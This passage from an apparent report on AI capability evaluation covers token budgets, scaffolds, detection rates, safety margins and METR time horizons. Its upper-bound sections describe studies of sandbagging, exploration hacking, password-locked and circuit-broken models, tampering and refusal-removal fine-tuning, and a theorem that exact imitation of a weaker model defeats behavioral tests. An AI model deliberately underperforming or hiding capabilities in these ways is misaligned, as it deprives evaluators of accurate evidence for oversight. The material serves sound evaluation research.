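A tester who runs each task once can't tell these cases apart. Under the beta-binomial model from the previous section, a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task lowers the ten-attempt figure from 65% to 52%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 26%.

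Extra attempts also help less when the user can't recognize a success. A hacker can run an attack and see whether it works, but checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, let models submit answers repeatedly within one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. A score obtained with such feedback is a lower bound only for users who have an equivalent way to check their answers.

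Ten attempts also use ten times the budget of one, unless each gets a smaller budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

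### Larger computing budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular ran a parallel test with up to 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

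These attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At a 10% success rate, an attacker would therefore pay about $100 per success. Irregular proposes choosing the budget that minimizes this cost per success. That is a sensible way to save money, but it can set the budget too low for a safety test, because a well-funded attacker may keep going long after each extra success has become expensive.

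A fixed token budget hides an agent's ability on the hardest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. In one test, a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

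A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It depends heavily on the token budget. For the most capable models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. On the multi-step ranges, AISI measured gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no special skill from the operator.

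Outside cybersecurity the results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much more room than published evaluations usually do on five other benchmarks. The last column below divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, measured in factors of ten:

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M → 10M tokens | 11.7 | 11.7 |
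| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's budget grew by only about 40%, but relative to its size, that increase improved scores nearly as much as the one on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues nonetheless describe TerminalBench as having little headroom beyond the usual budget. The 7.3 million figure is an estimate converted from a time limit, so the rate of improvement is rough. But it is consistent with their finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out.

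Newer models usually gain more from large budgets than older models do. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate each new model's capability by more than the last one's, making progress look slower than it is.

### Changing the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) isolated the effect of scaffolding on a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each under three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second has the model write a plan before carrying it out, and the third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

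On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 6 and 20 points for the other four models. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the data did not support this.

The paper's headline figure for Opus is higher, at 28 points. It excludes runs that a software defect interrupted, which the main analysis counted as wrong answers. It is probably a less reliable measure of scaffolding alone, because ReAct, the worst scaffold in that comparison, also had a different set of tools. Comparing the best and worst of three noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the gap.

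METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that a more elaborate scaffold may add nothing. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. If the products were much better, METR's published time horizons would be too low. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat its ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a tie. Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% of the resamples for GPT-5.

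METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. One likely reason the products did not do better is that their makers designed them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR describes its adaptation of both products as still rough, so a more polished adaptation might improve their results moderately.

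These results don't contradict Starace's, since the tasks and scaffolds were different. The size of an elicitation gap depends on how good the weaker set-up already was. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation effort and 62% with high effort. METR compared two fairly strong set-ups.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) was an earlier attempt to put all such gains on one scale. It estimated how much more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement as each technique. Most of the techniques surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates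 relied on published results for models that are now long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### Papers that test old models

Academic papers often report what an old or weakly elicited model did, and readers take the result as a finding about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how common this is. Its September 2026 revision covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the details from each paper.

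On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, papers still most often used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as their main model.

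The gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when testing took place. Only 18% of those with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing was 180 days before publication. Other assumptions put the median gap between 3.8 and 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a scored model, the median was 3.5 points. Researchers who report their test dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the median for the whole literature could be higher than 3.5.

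Unreported settings are a clearer problem. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Among papers on these models, 21% reported in the full text whether the mode was on. Across all papers, 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

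Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a current model would overturn. They also found no clear sign that papers reporting poor AI performance had used weaker models than those reporting good performance. Their audit covers applied research, not developers' dangerous-capability tests, but when a paper omits the date or settings, readers can't tell how loose a lower bound it provides.

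### How far the tests can trail the models

AI models keep improving, so a testing program produces a series of lower bounds on a rising level of capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how far those bounds fall behind. They put all dangers on a single scale, where y_t is the true danger level of the most capable AI system at time t. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test has detected a danger. It can't exceed y_t because they assume there are no false alarms.

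How close the estimate gets depends on the test sensitivity r(y), the rate at which tests detect dangers around level y. The probability that no test detects anything above level y is:

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − y)), and the estimate settles, on average, about 1/k below the true value. The average shortfall is about half a unit when k is 2 and about two units when k is 0.5.

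In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and a regulator wants to know when systems pass level 5. Tests with a sensitivity of 2 detect the crossing after another half unit of progress on average. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have about an 8% chance of not detecting it by the top of the scale. If evaluators have built few tests for dangers above level 6, so that sensitivity there falls to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40% for the weaker tests and about 9% for the stronger ones.

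The 1/k shortfall applies on the day of a test. Until the next test, the published bound stays where it is while AI systems improve. If the true danger level rises by g units a month and tests take place every T months, the average shortfall just before the next test is about:

1/k + gT

With a sensitivity of 2 and one unit of progress a month, the shortfall can reach 6.5 units if testing happens every six months, and 1.5 if it happens monthly. More frequent testing cannot bring it below half a unit, because the tests themselves cause that part. The right interval therefore depends on how fast systems are improving. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons, measured at 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the best models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months.

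Frequent testing also requires harder tests, because in Bova and colleagues' model, rerunning a test that an earlier system passed adds no information. They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Spending it all on the current level makes the shortfall grow as systems move beyond the tests, while spending it all on a distant threshold means nobody sees systems approaching it.

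The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues considered using published results from METR and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but concluded that it was too difficult to infer sensitivities from them. Real tests also produce false alarms, and progress is less orderly than in the mathematical model. AISI finds that newer AI models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. These details affect the calculated chances of missing a threshold, but not the case for retesting as systems improve.

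### Reporting a lower bound

A lower bound has to allow for luck as well as weak elicitation. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at the 32-step range give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 30%. If the attempts were independent and the successes genuine, a report could state that the model completes the range at least 30% of the time in AISI's set-up, and that it might succeed more often in a better one.

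Luck becomes a bigger problem when testers try many set-ups and publish the best score. Suppose 20 set-ups each have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester runs each one on its own sample of 50 tasks. There is a 70% chance that at least one scores 18% or more. Testers should search widely for a good set-up, then rerun the best one on new tasks and compute the bound from those results alone.

The report should describe the elicitation method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the exact model version, prompts, tools, scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts, and whether the model learned which answers were correct. It should also state how much of each resource was used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer's framework lists fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups, but could say more about the computing power used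 for fine-tuning and the resources it expects attackers to have. Outside testers may not know these details. METR, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Reports should plot the score at several token budgets, as both AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase. For example, a model that goes from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They count anything below 1 point as weak growth. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models exceeded that threshold at 50 million tokens.

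A flat curve is weaker evidence of a model's limits than it looks, because it may reflect the scaffold's limits instead. On three of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving similar answers, even though it had tokens left. The model might have done better with a scaffold that pushed it toward new ideas.

Finally, the report needs the date of the test. A valid lower bound on a fixed model stays true, but it becomes less informative as people find better ways to use the model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% on memory flaws was useless for judging risk once other researchers had reached 71%. Falling token prices have a similar effect because more people can afford large token budgets. A developer that relies on an old score should retest when a better scaffold appears or prices fall sharply, even if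 the model hasn't changed.

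## What it takes to put an upper bound on capability

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task. To show that it can't do better than a given score, an evaluator has to argue that nobody who uses the model will get more out of it than the test did, and that the model won't do better in use of its own accord. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer splits this argument into premises that an evaluator can check separately.

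### A stand-in for the adversary

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation by its upper bound, the highest score that given models will reach on some measure of risk in a given setting. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator writes tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, gets the models to perform as well as possible on them, and extrapolates from the results to an upper limit on the original measure.

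The evaluator can't test the people who will later misuse the model, or watch the model in situations that haven't happened yet. So the evaluator tests a substitute that is at least as dangerous as the real adversary. The essay calls this substitute a bounding adversary. If it can't reach a dangerous score, the real adversary shouldn't be able to either.

To evaluate misuse by people, a red team stands in for the attackers, on the premise that it is better than they are at misusing the model. The evaluator can support that premise by comparing the two groups' labor and skill. In the essay's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Both groups can read the same published research, so a new technique doesn't automatically put the attackers ahead.

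The comparison fails if the attackers can draw on the work of the whole machine-learning community. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can improve the model for years after the test. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can rerun the test as techniques improve and respond if the score rises.

Bounding what the model might do unprompted requires a different substitute, because the model could hold back in the test and then, once in use, do something dangerous that no user asked for. The evaluator tests a copy of the model that it has prompted or trained to do the dangerous task as well as possible, and assumes that this copy does at least as well as the original would. Barnett and Thiergart consider this case harder than misuse, because a misuse test has to find only what people could extract, whereas a misaligned model might use abilities that no evaluator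 managed to bring out.

### Removing the causes of underperformance

The copy may deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging. It may also underperform because its training did not fully remove an aversion to harmful tasks, or because it imitates how a person would do the task when a less human approach would work better.

One way to deal with these causes is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research rests this method on three premises:

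- The evaluator has listed the plausible causes of underperformance.
- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- The ones it leaves are unlikely.

Aversion to harm should disappear if the training includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging could survive if the model holds back only on a few strategically important tasks that the training leaves out, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. The essay suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on harder problems, as models normally do. Ordinary training would probably remove a habit of holding back on many tasks, while holding back on a few would leave a suspicious dip in the model's scores. But evaluators can notice a dip only if they know what score to expect, and nobody knows that for unusual skills such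 as manipulating its own internal activity to fool a detector.

Evaluators can no longer assume that models can't work out how to sandbag. According to the essay, the models of its time were barely capable of such reasoning. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions, each with a note that high scores would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. After the researchers taught it that the evaluation had real consequences and that high scores would bring penalties, it sandbagged on 96%. The researchers supplied the motive, so the experiment doesn't show how often models sandbag without one.

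The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself and then measure its score on separate test tasks. This also has three premises:

- A model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training penalizes underperformance.
- Training removes what it penalizes.

Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If colluding with another model is one of the test tasks, and the model being evaluated holds back only on collusion, then training includes no task on which it holds back. Random assignment protects against this only when there are many tasks of each kind.

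The training can penalize underperformance only if people can recognize or demonstrate good performance, and they may not know what it looks like. For example, AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do, so training an agent to copy the experts might make it perform worse.

Even a good penalty can fail in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because a model that never tries a successful strategy can't be rewarded for it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way. In these experiments, reinforcement learning failed to bring back the hidden capability, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, quickly recovered it.

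### Fine-tuning and tampering

To check whether elicitation works, researchers use positive controls such as password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can measure the true capability with the password, then test how much of it a method recovers without the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), reinforcement learning was somewhat less reliable than fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations.

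In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt-based attacks with tampering, which changes a model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They borrowed this idea from engineering, where testers put a system whose failure could be dangerous under at least as much strain as it will face in use. They used eight methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. This gave them 65 models, including one released by other researchers. They attacked each with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering.

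The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Suppression method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
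| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. But fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, for no more than 16 steps, restored most of it. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood this fine-tuning, and it also impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more cautious estimate than prompts do. But on the other five models, the private attack exceeded the upper bound that fine-tuning would have set, and on the original model a prompt attack also scored higher than any tampering. Most of the 65 models are snapshots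 from eight training runs on one base model, so the 60-in-65 result may not hold for other models.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder variety, circuit-broken models, whose activations change along with their answers when the password is missing. According to Mahran's summary, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. The paper also tested steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, and it failed.

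Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got steering to work by overwriting a value instead of adding to it. They find a direction in the model's activations along which honest and sandbagging behavior differ, then set the activations to the honest value along that direction:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction, and t\* is the value found when the model behaves honestly. The password lock keeps accuracy low until the value along v passes a threshold, so a push that stops short of it has no effect.

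On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. On code writing, the method recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three specialized coding models, but only 39% in a general one.

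Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3% of the gap in the eleven models. In earlier experiments, which Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues found that noise raised the scores of two password-locked models. It also helped in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the prompt told the model to underperform. If noise has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a model is not hiding capabilities.

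On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, their new edit recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the password still unlocked nearly all of the model's ability. This conflicts with the fine-tuning success in *The Elicitation Game* and with Che and colleagues' results on representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking. The studies used different models and training set-ups, and fine-tuning that works in one set-up can evidently fail in another, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement has not shown that the capability is absent.

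The method also needs an example of honest behavior, which an evaluator of a real sandbagging model may not have. Without using the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of a hidden dangerous capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would need no elicitation. It instead supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which partly restores the capability, and uses the result as a substitute for honest behavior.

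The honest example can come from a harmless task. A direction learned from grade-school science questions recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a direction learned from a model that sandbagged because of its prompt recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to sandbag, so the evaluator needs an example from a model whose sandbagging has the same cause as that of the model being tested.

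In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI exercise in which the evaluators didn't know. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified one model correctly without training access and two with it. However, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model, but demonstrations of other tasks didn't help.

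The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, which is partly why it was unreliable for detecting sandbagging. This matters less for an upper bound, since the evaluator can use the higher score whatever caused the increase. The more serious limitation is that all the sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform. It might be harder to elicit the full capability of a model that sandbagged for its own reasons.

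Tampering results are hard to compare because researchers have chosen different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defenses and scoring rules in a common framework that developers could use for tampering tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to estimate an upper bound on gpt-oss-120b's capability before it released the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

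The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology skills, giving it a web browser, and its hacking skills, using 264 practice exercises. On one set of biological-threat questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

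OpenAI's o3, a stronger model available only through OpenAI's service, did better than the fine-tuned model on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two were about equal on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

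In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, made mistakes with tools or gave up too early. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Three further elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points on the hacking exercises. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching published code for flaws, but would attract attention on a live network.

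OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, even after extensive fine-tuning. This was a reasonable conclusion about what attackers could do in August 2025, because few of them would have had better training methods than OpenAI.

Wallace and colleagues' result is weaker as a lasting upper bound, because nobody can recall published weights. They note that they may not have reached the model's best performance, because their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Since then, AISI and others have measured large gains from bigger budgets on newer models, and anyone can now try bigger budgets on gpt-oss-120b.

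### Adding a safety margin

Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance in place, provided that a safety margin covers it. A simple way to set the margin is to look for the largest gain that better elicitation has produced on comparable models:

ceiling = upper confidence limit on the measured score + largest gain

Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate in this set-up is 28%. For the gain, the evaluator adds 29 points, the improvement Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed on software problems, which puts the ceiling at 57%. If the developer regards 60% as dangerous, the model passes.

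The ceiling changes if the evaluator treats the gain as a ratio or picks a different comparison, such as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on memory flaws:

| Comparison | Ceiling if the gain is added | Ceiling if the gain is a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33% to 62% | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 5% to 71% | 94% | above 100% |

The second comparison turns a pass into a fail and shows that a margin can be too small. Adding 29 points to GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% would have given a ceiling of 34%, less than half of what other researchers later got from the same model.

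The evaluator can narrow the choice of margin by asking how good the elicitation was before each gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% came from little elicitation effort, so a 29-point margin may be too large for a team that has already fine-tuned the model and given it a large budget. A better guide for such a team is the gain of four points or less that Wallace and colleagues found when they tried extra methods after their main training. That is a single result, though, from a model whose main weaknesses had little to do with hacking.

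To certify the ceiling, the evaluator would need to know the probability that the new model's gain exceeds all the earlier ones. If the new model is effectively a random draw from the same group as the n earlier models, that probability is at most 1/(n + 1), so with 19 earlier models it is at most 5%. If the evaluator allows another 5% for error in the measured score, the ceiling would hold at least 90% of the time.

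A new model is not a random draw, however. Newer models usually gain more from large budgets than older ones did, and the evaluator decides which models count as comparable. The earlier gains are also only the largest found so far. A safety margin is therefore a judgment about how much the test may have missed, and a report should explain its size instead of attaching a confidence level.

### The case against ceilings

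Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation can establish an upper bound on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out a model's best performance. More training or a new scaffold could always help. A model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might also pick up the rest from information it reads while working. Fine-tuning can't solve this where good examples don't exist, such as for finding a type of security flaw that humans have never discovered.

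They make an exception for misuse, which evaluators could in principle assess by being better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This requires giving evaluators something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it, and preventing theft of the weights. They wrote in 2024 that evaluations did not meet this standard, and they doubted that evaluators could match a well-funded state.

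This is close to Redwood Research's position on misuse. Redwood's ceiling applies to a specified attacker in a fixed setting, while Barnett and Thiergart reject a ceiling on everything a model could ever do. An evaluator could report the 57% above as the most that a criminal group without access to the weights would achieve using current techniques, then defend that claim by comparing the group with the evaluator's own red team.

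The disagreement is more serious for a model acting on its own. Redwood Research thinks training will probably remove sandbagging on tasks where people can judge the model's work, but it shares the worry about tasks where they can't. The usefulness of an upper bound then depends on how much of the danger lies in tasks people can judge.

Mahran's theorem about imitation is a different objection, and its conclusion depends on three conditions:

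- The model's reply depends only on the current input as the model perceives it, with no memory of earlier tests.
- The model can tell apart any two inputs that the weaker model can tell apart.
- The model knows how the weaker model behaves and can reproduce its replies exactly.

Suppose a weaker model represents an input s as W(s) and outputs E(W(s)), while a stronger model represents it as S(s) and distinguishes any two inputs that the weaker model distinguishes. Then there is a function h such that W(s) = h(S(s)) for every input. The stronger model can therefore output E(h(S(s))), which always matches the weaker model's output. If it does, no behavioral test, however long or adaptive, can tell the two models apart.

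The theorem shows that such replies exist, but not that a real model could work them out. When a clever prompt recovers a hidden capability, the imitation was not exact. Imperfect imitation can still fool evaluators. In AISI's exercise, the sandbagging models had learned to copy a weaker model, and the team looking for them could not reliably detect them by reading their answers or trying different prompts.

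Access to the weights partly answers this objection. Mahran accepts that fine-tuning, which produces a different model, can expose what tests of the original can't. But the theorem also applies to behavioral tests of the fine-tuned model. Inspecting the model's internals has a similar limit, because a tool that finds no sign of a capability may have discarded the information that would reveal it. The evaluator therefore has to rely on past evidence that fine-tuning breaks the kinds of concealment researchers have built, though the circuit-broken model from Le and colleagues is an exception.

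A safety margin does not solve the problem the theorem raises. A model that exactly imitates one scoring 20% could have a true capability of 40% or 100%, and gains measured on models that were not sandbagging cannot show which. An evaluator needs separate evidence against sandbagging before relying on the margin.

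## Intervals for how long a task a model can complete

METR publishes a 95% interval with its time horizons, and other researchers have reanalyzed the underlying data, so time horizons are a good case for examining what a capability interval includes and leaves out. The main figure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled human would work on the task. Models are typically several times faster than that on the tasks they complete.

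METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained problems with automatic scoring, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. When it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite used for most of the 2026 figures, has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

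### From pass rates to an interval

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, p is the predicted probability of success, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar problems, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate the result.

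The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the formula is:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a slope of about 0.6. The predicted success rate on a 24-hour task is still 40%, and raising the success rate at 12 hours from 50% to 55% would move the 50% horizon to almost 17 hours.

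METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which creates many artificial versions of the data set. For each version, METR draws task families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task in the same way, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of these horizons, and it shows roughly how much the estimate would vary if METR had built a different set of similar tasks.

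A model's attempts at the same task mostly agree, so extra attempts, like repeated prompts, add little information. Resampling only the attempts would therefore make the interval far too narrow. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of sets of attempts in METR's data were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

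A few tasks can strongly affect a model's score at a particular length. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours was based on only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, and the bootstrap interval would not show how narrow the improvement was.

### Near the end of the task suite

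The intervals became wider and more lopsided as models approached the longest tasks. The last two columns below show how far each limit is from the central estimate.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, version 1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 | 2.7 |
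| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), version 1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The upper limit is weaker because it depends on tasks the model fails, and few tasks in the suite are hard enough for it to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A bootstrap draw that leaves out most of the other five contains very few failures on long tasks, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The limits of 66 and 55 hours are longer than any task in the suite, so they depend on the curve keeping its assumed shape where there are no data. A model that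 solved every task would have no finite upper limit.

Including more long tasks helps narrow the interval. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The central estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, but its upper limit fell from more than 20 hours to about 12. However, only 5 of those 31 tasks had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

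The larger suite was also too easy for the early version of Mythos Preview that METR tested. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder. METR reported the horizon as "at least 16 hours" and, in May 2026, added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

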